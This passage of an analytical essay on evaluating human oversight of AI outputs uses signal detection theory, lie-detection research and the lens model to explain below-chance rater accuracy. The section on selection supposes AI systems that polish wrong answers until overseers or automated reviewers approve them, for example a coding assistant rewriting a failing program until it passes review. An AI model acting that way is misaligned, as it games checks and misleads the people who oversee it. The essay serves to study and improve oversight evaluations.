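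Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023), in the notebook *A tutorial for deception detection analysis*, fitted the model to artificial data that mimic a real experiment, with 4,240 verdicts by 106 judges on 40 videos. When they left out the differences between videos, *d′* was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to +0.10. Including those differences left *d′* at zero but made the interval about four times as wide, from −0.37 to +0.36. The videos varied much more in how honest the speakers looked than the judges varied in how readily they suspected a lie.

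One group of judges, untrained in spotting lies, had a *d′* of −0.22. The full model's interval ran from −0.67 to +0.21, so these judges may well have discriminated slightly better than chance. If the group contained a third of the judges, an analysis that ignored the videos would have given a margin of error of only about ±0.16, and a researcher using it would have reported below-chance discrimination.

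Comparisons between groups that see the same items are more precise, because the peculiarities of the items largely cancel out. Judges given bogus training had a *d′* 0.30 higher than untrained judges, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.56. But a difference between two groups does not show that either group's *d′* is below zero.

### How pooling can create a negative *d′*

Some researchers pool all the raters' verdicts and calculate a single *d′* from the combined approval rates. The pooled *d′* can have the opposite sign from the raters' own. Suppose two raters both have a *d′* of +1. One is lenient and approves 93% of correct outputs and 69% of incorrect ones, while the other is strict and approves 31% and 7%. The lenient rater judges 20 correct and 80 incorrect outputs, and the strict rater judges 80 correct and 20 incorrect ones. Together they approve 43% of the correct outputs and 57% of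 the incorrect ones, which gives a pooled *d′* of −0.34.

This could happen if a company sends its most doubtful outputs to one team and that team happens to be lenient. If both raters had judged equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, the pooled *d′* would have been +0.62, which is too low but has the right sign.

The correction described earlier for approval rates of 0% or 100% can cause a similar error. If a rater approves everything in a test with 5 correct and 20 incorrect outputs, her corrected approval rates are 5.5/6, or 92%, for correct outputs and 20.5/21, or 98%, for incorrect ones. Her *d′* is then −0.60, although she treated both kinds of output alike. It would be zero if the test had equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.

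Zloteanu and Vuorre point out that deleting such raters wastes data and that correcting their rates biases *d′*. A mixed model requires neither step, because it estimates each rater's values partly from the other raters' verdicts. A rater who approved all five correct outputs gets a high but finite estimate.

### Errors in the answer key

Even a large and well-analysed set of verdicts can have a low score for reasons unrelated to misleading outputs. The answer key may be wrong, although random errors in it cannot push a good rater below 50% as long as most of the key is right. They pull every score towards 50%, from above or below. If a rater's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the answers in the key are wrong at random, her expected score is ½ + (*a* − ½)(1 − 2*e*). A rater with a true accuracy of 80% would score 74% if a tenth of the key were wrong.

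Systematic errors in the answer key can distort scores more than random ones. If the people who wrote the key overlooked a subtle flaw that appears in many of the outputs, raters who notice it will be marked wrong, so more careful raters will score lower.

The answer key in TASTE records researchers' preferences, not how the proposed research would turn out. For each pair, the answer comes from one researcher who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, felt strongly confident, and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. Other researchers' scores agreed with the key 77% of the time. If all the researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 87% of the time.

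Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to a researcher misreading a proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that each proposal received about ten minutes of attention and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The estimate matches the schedule, which gave each researcher 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them.

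Raters may also apply a different standard from the one behind the answer key. Baig and colleagues told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models saw the same instruction but often focused on that anyway. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs per model. A model that chose the more direct proposal would have lost points in TASTE even if it had judged directness correctly.

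### Reversed buttons and codes

If an experimenter mixes up the codes for "approve" and "reject", a score of 60% becomes 40%. The mistake is easy to make. In Vuorre and Zloteanu's notebook, the software stores the categories "No" and "Yes" as 1 and 2, and the code subtracts 1 to match the judges' answers, which are 0 or 1. If the software had stored the categories in the opposite order, the code would have marked every right verdict as wrong.

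Raters can cause the same problem by misunderstanding which button means "correct". If only a few do, the average may still look normal, but their individual scores will be far below everyone else's. Someone with a true accuracy of 90% would score 10%.

A few very easy items can reveal reversed codes or buttons. A rater who falls for persuasive errors will still reject a program that crashes as soon as she runs it. If she is recorded as approving several such programs and rejecting working ones, a reversal is a more likely explanation than misleading outputs.

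### The worst of many results

A low score means less if the experimenter picked it out after looking at many. If 19 judges each guessed independently on 92 pairs, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one would get 38 or fewer right. Chance alone could therefore easily explain the lowest score in the main TASTE results.

Baig and colleagues also tested all 19 models with four versions of the instructions, which either included or left out the scoring guide and examples of the researchers' judgments. The lowest of the 76 resulting scores was 35%, by Claude Opus 5 with the examples but no scoring guide. That is about 32 right answers, and a guesser would be at least that far from 46 only about once in 200 tests. But among 76 independent guessers, at least one would score that low about one time in six. (The real scores are not independent, because the models judged the same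 pairs, so this is only a rough guide.)

The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 76 tests, it lowers the limit from 36 right answers to 29, or 32%. The score for Opus 5 is above that.

A plausible explanation for the 35% is that the examples misled Opus 5. Baig and colleagues noticed that models given examples often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. However, the examples helped several other models, and Opus 5 scored 51% with the scoring guide alone. To find out whether examples mislead Opus 5, someone would have to name that one comparison in advance and test it on new pairs. Similarly, an experimenter who calculates *d′* separately for outputs with a suspicious feature, as the previous section recommended, should choose the feature before seeing the verdicts.

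### Questions that most people get wrong

Experimenters sometimes choose questions because people got them wrong in a pilot study. If they then report the pilot raters' score on those questions, the score is low because of the selection. Suppose ten pilot raters guess on 200 two-choice questions, and the experimenter keeps those that three or fewer got right. She will keep about 34 questions, and the pilot raters' score on them will be about 26%. New raters who also guess will score about 50% on the same questions.

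New raters may also do badly because some questions reliably lead people to the wrong answer. For example, many people who know little about Australia will say that its capital is Sydney. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), the psychologist Asher Koriat found that people's confidence in an answer to such questions depended on how many others chose it, rather than on whether it was correct. When most people got a question wrong, the wrong answers came with more confidence than the right ones. Koriat later suggested that this happens because people draw on a largely shared stock of associations and impressions. If most of these point to the wrong answer, most people will choose it and feel sure, because little comes to mind against it.

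A below-chance score on such questions can therefore be real and repeatable, because the wrong answers do look better to people. But the experimenter selected those questions, so the score may be a poor guide to how people would do on the questions they normally see. Raters' confidence cannot reveal the problem either, since they may be most confident where they are most often wrong.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued for representative sampling of questions in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991). Their participants were overconfident on general-knowledge questions that researchers had selected, but not when they compared the populations of German cities drawn at random. The two sets covered different subjects, which weakens the comparison. Still, the selection of questions clearly can change a score even when the same people take the test.

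Suppose overseers judge 80% of ordinary outputs correctly but only 30% of persuasive ones. If 5% of the outputs they see at work are persuasive, their accuracy there is 77.5%. In a test where half the outputs are persuasive, it is 55%, and in one where 90% are, it is 35%. Keeping each question's most popular wrong answer, as the study by Wen and colleagues did, could also lower a score.

Selection can also hide a judge's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in TASTE, then graded and filtered them before any researcher saw them. The filtering probably removed many of the weak proposals the model could recognise, leaving differences it was less able to detect. That would tend to move its score closer to 50% rather than below it, and its score of 45% is well within the range expected from guessing.

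A random sample of the outputs overseers see at work avoids these distortions, but it may contain too few persuasive errors to study. The experimenter can add more if she knows how common they are at work. She then calculates accuracy separately for each kind of output and weights each result by how common that kind is at work. In the example above, the persuasive outputs would count for 5% of the overall score, however many were in the test.

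## What does research on human lie detection lead us to expect?

For more than eighty years, psychologists have run experiments much like oversight evaluations. Some people tell truths and lies, and other people judge which statements are true, while the researchers know the correct answers. Lies differ from wrong AI outputs in important ways, but these hundreds of experiments are the best available guide to how often a group of judges scores below 50% for ordinary reasons.

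### Slightly better than a coin

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) covers 206 documents, the earliest from 1941, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. It includes only experiments in which people aged 17 or over judged strangers on the spot, without training, a polygraph or other aids. In a typical experiment, about 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, each lasting just under a minute. Exactly half of the statements were lies in nearly nine out of ten samples, so guessing would have scored 50% in those samples.

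On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, believing 61% of the truths and catching 47% of the lies. If believing a statement counts as approving it, the true approval rate was 61% and the false approval rate was 53%. The mean *d′* was 0.24, and the average rates imply a *c* of about −0.2.

That mild lean towards believing people is called truth bias. It makes judges more accurate on truths than on lies, a pattern known as the veracity effect. The communication researcher Timothy Levine warns in *Deception and Deception Detection* that an overall accuracy figure hides this difference and does not carry over to settings with a different share of lies. Bond and DePaulo estimate that judges like theirs would score roughly 60% where almost everyone was honest and 48% where almost everyone was lying. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses their data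 with this problem in mind, since nearly all the experiments used an even mix of truths and lies, which few people meet in daily life.

Bond and DePaulo argue that 54% accuracy reflects some ability to detect lies. Accuracy varies so little between judges that four percentage points above chance is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than about 60% of the effects social psychologists study. This effect size, *d*, is measured relative to the differences between judges, unlike the *d′* of signal detection theory, so it can be large even when people make many mistakes.

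### How unusual is a low score?

In 292 of the samples, judges sorted statements into lies and truths. A quarter of these samples averaged 50% accuracy or less, half averaged 54% or less, and a quarter averaged 58% or more. The lowest score was 31% and the highest was 73%.

Most of the extreme scores came from experiments with few judgments. When Bond and DePaulo plotted accuracy against the number of judgments, the points formed a funnel that narrowed towards 54%. They estimated that 45% of the variance between samples came from chance differences in who took part as a judge. Without that variance, the standard deviation between studies was 4.52 points, around a weighted mean of 53.46%.

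If the true accuracies of studies follow a bell curve, Bond and DePaulo's figures imply that about 22% of studies would have a true accuracy below 50%. This is a rough estimate that Bond and DePaulo do not calculate themselves. A true accuracy of 41.5%, like that of the rater in Case B, would be 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, and only about one study in 250 would have a lower true accuracy.

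The first of these figures is more reliable than the second. Real distributions often have more extreme cases than a bell curve does. Part of the 4.52-point spread also comes from differences between the sets of statements, because some experimenters happened to record unusually transparent or unusually misleading speakers. And observed scores vary more than the true accuracies behind them. In the chart of all 292 samples, about nine are at 41% or lower.

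For an oversight evaluation with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, a score of 48% would therefore be unremarkable, but 41.5% on a large test would be hard to explain by the usual variation between studies. This comparison requires balanced accuracy, so it does not apply directly to the raw error rates Wen and colleagues reported.

### Studies differ more in trust than in skill

The most useful finding for oversight is that in studies where judges caught more lies, they usually disbelieved more truths as well. Across 207 samples, Bond and DePaulo found a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies. The two would have risen together if some studies just had better judges or clumsier liars than others. Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ mainly in the judges' threshold for believing a statement, not in their ability to tell lies from truths. The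 share of statements that judges believed had a true standard deviation of about 8 points, against 4.5 for accuracy, and had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.008).

The table compares two invented groups of judges, who both have the average *d′* of 0.24, with the rater in Case B.

| Judges | Truths believed | Lies caught | *d′* | Accuracy, half lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 76% | 32% | +0.24 | 54% |
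| Suspicious | 47% | 63% | +0.24 | 55% |
| Case B | 48% | 35% | −0.44 | 41.5% |

The trusting judges catch fewer lies than the rater in Case B, but they still find truths more believable than lies. Differences of this size between studies are normal, since accuracy on lies averaged just under 48%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Reviewers could therefore miss two-thirds of the errors in AI outputs and still tell correct outputs from incorrect ones about as well as people ordinarily tell truths from lies.

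### The statement matters more than the judge

In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, on whether some people detect lies better than others. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018) reports that they analysed 247 samples and found hardly any sign of such differences. They estimated the reliability of judges' scores at 0.13, where 1 would mean that a test ranked people with perfect consistency. A judge who did well on one set of statements would therefore have almost no advantage on the next.

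According to Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022), the 2008 analysis put the standard deviation between speakers at about seven times that between judges. Judges largely agree about who looks honest, so a speaker's credibility affects the verdict more than the judge's skill does.

Levine attributes this agreement to demeanour, a package of behaviours and impressions that people take in as a whole. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), he calls speakers "matched" if their demeanour fits their honesty and "mismatched" if it does not, as with smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers. Judges systematically get mismatched speakers wrong, so a set of recordings with too many of them can produce a score well below chance, even though the judges and their habits are the same as in any other study.

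He uses a related idea to explain why the average is 54% rather than 50%. A small proportion of people are such bad liars that almost everyone sees through them, while for most people, seeming honest is unrelated to being honest. This could plausibly produce the observed average. If 16% of lies were obvious to everybody and every other verdict was a coin flip, judges would catch 58% of the lies, believe 50% of the truths, and score 54% overall. Similarly, a few programs that crash immediately could lift the average in an oversight evaluation above 50%, even if overseers were guessing, or doing slightly worse than guessing, on everything else.

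Levine, Daiku and Masip used data from 50 students to test how much the choice of speakers matters. Each student answered eight questions, four of them falsely, and judged the other students' answers, which gave 19,348 usable verdicts. Average accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 points across judges and 8 points across speakers.

The researchers then drew thousands of smaller simulated experiments from these verdicts. The table shows how much the overall score varied across simulated experiments of 1,000 verdicts each.

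| Speakers | Judges | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.0 points |
| 2 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 2 | 2.3 points |

With a single speaker, the score from 1,000 judges was barely more stable than the score from 200 (6.7 points). Levine, Daiku and Masip recommend at least 500 verdicts in total, and at least 20 speakers for a panel of 50 judges. They advise readers to distrust any score below 45% or above 65% that comes from fewer verdicts or only a few speakers.

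Later work suggests that accuracy may depend more on the individual statement than on the speaker. Most experiments used only one statement from each speaker, so they couldn't separate the two effects. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* reports more than 45,000 verdicts on several statements from each speaker. Individual statements accounted for 21% of the variance in accuracy, mostly because truths were easier to judge than lies. Judges accounted for less than 0.01%. Speakers had no general effect, so the same person could be easy to judge in one statement and hard to judge in the next.

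If this holds for AI systems too, it would make more sense for an evaluator to look for particular outputs that fool people than to expect a model to be uniformly misleading. *Deceptively simple* describes how researchers calculate *d′* and *c* for each speaker as well as for each judge. A speaker's *d′* measures how easily people can tell that speaker's lies from truths, and *c* measures how believable the speaker is in general. Either way, an evaluator can do the same calculation for each AI system, or each type of task, to see where below-chance discrimination comes from.

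### Confidence, experience and training

The analysis of 45,000 verdicts found that differences between judges accounted for 46% of the variance in confidence. Confidence was almost unrelated to skill, because judges had little skill and so varied little in it. An overseer's confidence in a verdict may therefore reflect only how confident that person generally is.

Professional experience seems to help little in detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's data included more than 2,800 police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies. In the 20 comparisons where these experts and laypeople judged the same statements, the experts did no better (*d* = −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.06). Across the wider set of studies, experts were more sceptical, believing 52% of statements compared with 56% for non-experts.

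Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) found the opposite bias when they asked students and police investigators to judge prison inmates' confessions, half of which were false. The investigators were more confident than the students and more inclined to accept a confession as true, but they were not more accurate. In a second experiment, telling everyone in advance that half of the confessions were false removed the investigators' bias but did not make them more accurate. In *‘I’d know a false confession if I saw one’* (Honts, Kassin and Craig, 2013), 401 students judged confessions by juveniles in custody, and their accuracy was also poor.

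Training can even make people worse at detecting lies. Kassin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some people committed a mock crime, others did not, and all denied it. Observers who had learned the verbal and visual signs of lying taught in the Reid technique, an interrogation method widely used by American police, judged the denials less accurately than untrained observers did, and with more confidence. In *To Catch a Liar* (2009), Levine reports that people who had just watched *Lie to Me*, a television drama about a psychologist who reads body language, caught no more liars than other people and wrongly accused more honest speakers.

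Familiarity with the speaker helped somewhat. In 21 comparisons that Bond and DePaulo collected, judges who had seen the speaker before scored 55.9%, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not. An overseer who knows how a system normally writes might have a similar advantage, although it would help her little if the system writes equally well when it is wrong.

### When people do worse than chance

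Levine and his colleagues deliberately produced scores below chance by changing the questions an interviewer asked. In their experiments, students played a trivia game for money with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The experimenter left the room with the answers within easy reach, and the partner suggested cheating. Some students did. An interviewer later asked all the students whether anyone had cheated, and new participants watched recordings of the interviews and judged who was lying.

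The judges scored 50% or worse when the interviewer followed up with "Why should I believe you?", but 70% when the follow-up was about what the partner would say. According to Levine, the first question surprises honest people, so they hesitate and look guilty. The second is easy for honest students, who know what happened, but awkward for cheaters, who don't know whether their partner has confessed. In *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare report six similar studies. Accuracy was above 70% in three of them, and two showed "negative diagnostic utility", meaning that the questions led judges to do worse than guessing.

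These are the most convincing below-chance results in lie detection, because the researchers predicted the direction in advance and replicated the effect. They also had a specific mechanism, in which the question changed how honest and dishonest people behaved, so a cue that judges normally find reasonable led them to the wrong answer.

Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) report a more disputed case in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*. They asked people to judge videos of liars and truth-tellers while either squinting, which was meant to induce distrust, or widening their eyes, to induce trust. Trusting participants judged liars to be more deceitful than truth-tellers (*d* = 1.07). Distrustful participants judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars (*d* = −0.89 in the first study and −2.09 in the second). Stel and colleagues attributed part of the effect to false beliefs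 about how liars behave, which distrustful people seemed to rely on more.

Levine doubts both the result and the explanation. Most popular signs of lying, such as looking away or fidgeting, have almost no connection with lying, so someone who relies on them should score about 50%. Scoring far below chance requires a cue that is strongly related to honesty in the opposite direction from what the judge assumes, or a set of mismatched speakers who do not represent people in general. He adds that people tend to rely more on the more informative cues, as a 2011 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond found.

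In their *Response* (2021), Stel and van Dijk argue that earlier experiments induced suspicion, which is uncertainty about someone's motives, whereas theirs induced distrust, an expectation that the motives are bad. They also name hand movements as a misleading cue, because liars tend to move their hands less than truth-tellers but many people believe the opposite. Hand movements were mentioned by 27.8% of participants. Stel and van Dijk concede that false beliefs explain only part of the effect. The two sides also disagree about a 2005 experiment on training that Levine co-authored. Levine cites it as evidence that teaching people the wrong cues does not push them below chance, while Stel and van Dijk cite it as an example of below-chance accuracy.

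Levine's logic is sound, and one cue that a minority of participants mentioned seems too weak to explain a *d* of −2.09. But if trusting and distrustful participants saw the same recordings, his alternative explanation, mismatched speakers, cannot alone explain why only the distrustful ones were fooled. The videos also showed body language without speech. Bond and DePaulo found an average accuracy of 50.5% for silent video, so accuracy on a small set of clips could easily fall below chance. Until someone repeats the experiment with many more speakers, it is weak evidence that distrust in general makes people score below chance.

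### From lies to wrong outputs

A wrong AI answer need not be a lie, which is the most obvious difference from human lie detection. A liar knows the truth and may show the effort of hiding it, whereas a language model can produce correct and incorrect answers in the same way. The absence of these signs of effort matters less than it seems to, however. Bond and DePaulo argue that judges mostly imagine the anxious, guilt-ridden liar, and that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying.

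The lack of a face or voice in text should not matter much either. In Bond and DePaulo's comparisons, people who read a transcript distinguished lies from truths better than people who watched silent video, and about as well as those who heard the speaker.

A bigger difference is that overseers can often check the output. The judges in these experiments had to decide at once, using only what they saw and heard. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies days or months later, through evidence or from someone else. Levine argues that people do much better when they can assess plausibility, look up facts or draw on their own knowledge. An overseer who can run a program or search the source text should therefore beat 54%. The experts in *EduPanel* had a *d′* of about 1.1, more than four times the average for lie detection. They caught a slightly smaller share of errors than the average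 judge does of lies, but only because they approved outputs so readily.

For the same reason, the finding that experts are no better than laypeople at detecting lies probably does not transfer to judging AI outputs. Finding bugs, unlike spotting liars, draws on an established body of knowledge, so a programmer will usually find more of them than someone who has never written code.

The size of truth bias may not transfer either. Bond and DePaulo think people hesitate to call a statement a lie because this amounts to calling the speaker a liar. Rejecting an AI output doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so the bias could be weaker. In the disputes that Berger and colleagues analysed, people leaned towards rejecting the AI's advice. On the other hand, overseers in daily work may not be looking for errors. In Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what they hear until something makes them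 suspicious. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant, whom real participants almost never suspect. People who take part in an oversight evaluation know that some outputs may be wrong, so they may catch a larger share of errors in the test than at work.

Selection is the difference most likely to push scores below chance. The speakers in lie-detection experiments were mostly ordinary people, not chosen for their success at fooling others. AI developers, by contrast, may have trained a model to produce outputs that people approve of. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that a language model was better than people at rewriting lies so that an automated lie detector classified them as true. They did not test whether the rewritten lies also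 fooled human judges.

The data from Levine, Daiku and Masip suggest roughly how far selection alone could lower accuracy. Their judges averaged 55% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 8 points between speakers. If an experimenter kept only the 10% of speakers whom people had misjudged most often and showed the same recordings to a new panel, the new panel would be right only about 41% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Accuracy would fall this far without the judges becoming more gullible or the speakers getting better at lying.

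## How can wrong outputs come to look better than right ones?

Selecting speakers whom people tend to misjudge lowers accuracy because, among these speakers, looking honest no longer goes with being honest. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's mid-twentieth-century lens model separates how well a cue predicts the truth from how people use the cue.

### What a cue is worth and how people use it

In the lens model, each cue that an overseer might use to judge an output has a validity, which is its correlation with the truth, and a utilisation, which is its correlation with the overseer's verdicts.

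Suppose quotations are the only cue connecting an overseer's verdicts to the truth. Correct outputs tend to contain more of them, with a validity of +0.3, and she tends to approve outputs that contain them, with a utilisation of +0.5. The correlation between her verdicts and the truth is then 0.3 × 0.5, or +0.15. Now suppose a new AI system puts more quotations into its wrong answers than its right ones, so that the validity is −0.3. The correlation becomes −0.15, and she discriminates worse than chance even though her habits haven't changed.

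Real judges use many cues at once. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, express accuracy in that case as a product of three numbers:

*r* = *R*ₜ × *R*ⱼ × *G*

Here *r* is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. *R*ₜ measures how well the best weighted combination of cues predicts the truth, and *R*ⱼ measures how well a weighted combination of the same cues predicts the judge's verdicts. The matching index, *G*, is the correlation between those two predictions. It is +1 if the judge weights the cues ideally and −1 if she weights them in exactly the opposite way.

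### Why people are poor at detecting lies

Hartwig and Bond used the lens model in four meta-analyses to compare two explanations for why people are right only 54% of the time when they judge whether someone is lying. People may rely on the wrong cues, or lies may differ so little from truths that no cue helps much.

The first measured how strongly 66 cues correlated with being judged a liar, across 153 samples of speakers. The strongest were seeming incompetent (0.59) and failing to place events in their context (0.50). In surveys, people most often name looking away as a sign of lying, but eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with judgments of lying. People evidently have limited insight into which cues they use.

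The next meta-analysis compared how strongly 57 cues were related to people's verdicts and to actual lying. The two sets of correlations agreed fairly well (0.59), and people didn't reliably use any cue in the wrong direction. They mostly went wrong by overrating cues. The average strength of a cue's correlation was 0.25 with verdicts and 0.09 with lying.

Since those figures came from different studies, Hartwig and Bond also looked at 25 samples in which researchers had measured both relations for the same speakers. The average agreement was higher, at 0.72. It was positive in 22 of the samples but ranged from −0.68 to +0.97. Judges were more accurate in samples with higher agreement.

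The last meta-analysis estimated the terms of the equation:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Cues predict lying only weakly, with a correlation of 0.36. If people weighted the cues ideally, the correlation between their judgments and the truth would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. In other kinds of judgment, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues to lying were that good, the same judges would reach about 0.47. Hartwig and Bond conclude that weak cues, rather than misuse of cues, are the main limit on lie detection, and that interviewers would do better to draw out stronger cues than to learn new ones.

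The 0.93 is less certain than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond calculated it indirectly, by dividing average accuracy by the other two averages, which came from different sets of studies. The equation also assumes that what the cues don't explain about the truth is uncorrelated with what they don't explain about the verdicts. Hartwig and Bond calculate that a small correlation, of the size researchers have found in other fields, would reduce *G* to between 0.73 and 0.86. That is still strongly positive, so their conclusion holds for lie detection in general, but the match could be negative in a particular set of recordings.

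Neither *R*ₜ nor *R*ⱼ can be negative, so accuracy can be negative only if *G* is. When cues are scarce, *R*ₜ is close to zero, and so is accuracy, however badly the judge chooses her cues. With the values for lie detection, even a *G* of −1 would give an accuracy of only −0.23. This fits Levine's argument that scoring far below chance requires strong, misleading cues.

### How selection can reverse a cue

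A cue that once pointed to correct outputs can come to point to wrong ones without any change in the overseer. Suppose her impressions of correct outputs average 1 and those of wrong outputs average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she sees one of each side by side, she picks the correct one about 76% of the time.

Now suppose that the AI system shows its first draft when it is right. When it is wrong, it writes *n* drafts, all of them wrong, and shows the most convincing. The overseer picks the correct output only if it makes a better impression than every one of those drafts. If the correct output makes an impression *x*, each wrong draft falls below it with probability Φ(*x*), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *x*. All *n* drafts fall below it with probability Φ(*x*)ⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives her expected score:

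*P* = ∫ φ(*x* − 1) Φ(*x*)ⁿ d*x*

The term φ(*x* − 1) is the bell curve for impressions of correct outputs. The table shows the results and her score if the system also picks the most convincing of *n* drafts when it is right.

| Drafts (*n*) | Average impression of the wrong output shown | Score if the system selects only when wrong | Score if it selects in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
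| 2 | 0.56 | 63.4% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 49.4% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 32.3% | 88.8% |

With four drafts, the best wrong one looks about as good as a typical correct output, and the overseer does no better than guessing. With ten, she is wrong about two-thirds of the time, even though neither her judgment nor the system's skill at writing convincing drafts has changed.

Selecting equally among right and wrong outputs helps the overseer, because the average gap between them is still 1, while the best of ten impressions varies less than a single impression does. Polish can therefore push overseers below chance only if wrong outputs gain more from it than right ones do.

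Wrong outputs can gain more than correct ones from the same selection if they vary more. Suppose the overseer's impressions of wrong outputs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Without selection, she is right 67% of the time. If the system shows her the most convincing of ten drafts for both the correct and the wrong output, she is right only 35% of the time, because the best wrong draft usually convinces her more than the best correct one. Wrong outputs may really vary more in some tasks, since a question often has one right answer but many wrong ones, some absurd and some very plausible.

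Unequal selection could easily arise in practice. A coding assistant might submit a working program as soon as it passes its tests, but keep rewriting a failing one until an automated reviewer accepts it. A company that fixes the errors its customers report will be left with those nobody noticed. Training on human approval could also have this effect, if making a wrong answer convincing is sometimes easier than making it right.

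### Texts that seem more human than human writing

Some of the clearest examples of reversed cues come from a different task, judging whether a person or an AI system produced something. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions for job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy or giving them immediate feedback made little difference.

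Although participants scored close to chance, the texts contained usable cues. Other readers, who did not have to guess the source, marked texts as nonsensical or repetitive. A rule that classified a text as AI-written if at least a third of its readers had marked it this way would have been right 58.8% of the time. Participants responded to these cues, but they also responded to cues that pointed to the wrong answer or were uninformative.

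| Feature of the text | What participants took it for | Where it was actually more common |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI writing | AI writing |
| Grammatical problems | AI writing | Human writing |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | AI writing | Human writing |
| First-person pronouns and family topics | Human writing | No clear difference |

Jakesch and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which texts people would judge to be human, and used them to produce AI texts optimised to seem human. New participants judged 65.7% of these texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of the human-written texts and 51.6% of ordinary AI texts. The first two rates correspond to a *d′* of about −0.36 for telling the optimised texts from human writing. As in the example with drafts, the selection was one-sided, because nobody had optimised the human texts. It also needed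 only a rough model of people's habits, since one of the classifiers, a language model, predicted individual judgments correctly just 58% of the time.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students 50 transcripts each from Turing tests, in which an interrogator questions a hidden "witness" and decides whether it is a person or a machine. The students were right 48.6% of the time, while the original interrogators had been right 64.8%.

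The evidence for the researchers' claim that 48.6% is below chance is weak. Even if the roughly 5,450 verdicts had been independent, the result would only just rule out guessing, and they were not independent, because about ten students judged each transcript.

The result is much stronger for one witness, the most successful version of GPT-4. The students judged it to be human 78% of the time, and actual people 58% of the time. These rates give a *d′* of about −0.57. They recognised ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine in 85% of cases. The overall score of 48.6% therefore combines easy cases with a witness that reliably fooled people. Rathi and colleagues had singled out this version of GPT-4 because it did best in the original test, which is again one-sided selection.

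The students' task may have been harder because, unlike the interrogators, they couldn't follow up on a suspicious answer. But the interrogators had volunteered through social media and the students took part for course credit, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. AI judges given the same transcripts did worse than either group. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time.

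### Faces that seem more real than photographs

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) applied the lens model to AI-made faces. They showed each of 124 White Americans 50 photographs of White people and 50 White faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human, with a *d′* of −0.49.

To find out why, the researchers asked 610 other people to rate the faces on 14 attributes without telling them that some were artificial. The AI faces seemed better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, and participants in the main experiment had taken all three qualities as signs of a real person. Together, these misread cues had a standardised effect of −0.67 on judgments, compared with +0.37 for the cues that people used correctly, such as attractiveness. The AI faces were more attractive,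 and people tended to judge attractive faces to be artificial.

A machine-learning model that used only these ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly, so the ratings contained plenty of information about which faces were real. Hartwig and Bond found the opposite in lie detection, where the cues are weak but people use them fairly well. The lens model analysis compared average judgments across all 200 faces, so a few unusually convincing ones are unlikely to explain the result.

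Miller and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 exaggerates whatever is most common in its training photographs, about 69% of which showed White people. This would make its White faces especially average, and average faces tend to look familiar. Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment fits this explanation. Participants judged 69.5% of White AI faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of real White faces. There was no such gap for other faces (50.5% for AI faces and 51.3% for real ones).

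In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed participants a real face next to one from StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator, and asked which was not real. Two groups of ordinary participants were each right only 42% of the time. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain this, because they had to pick one face from each pair.

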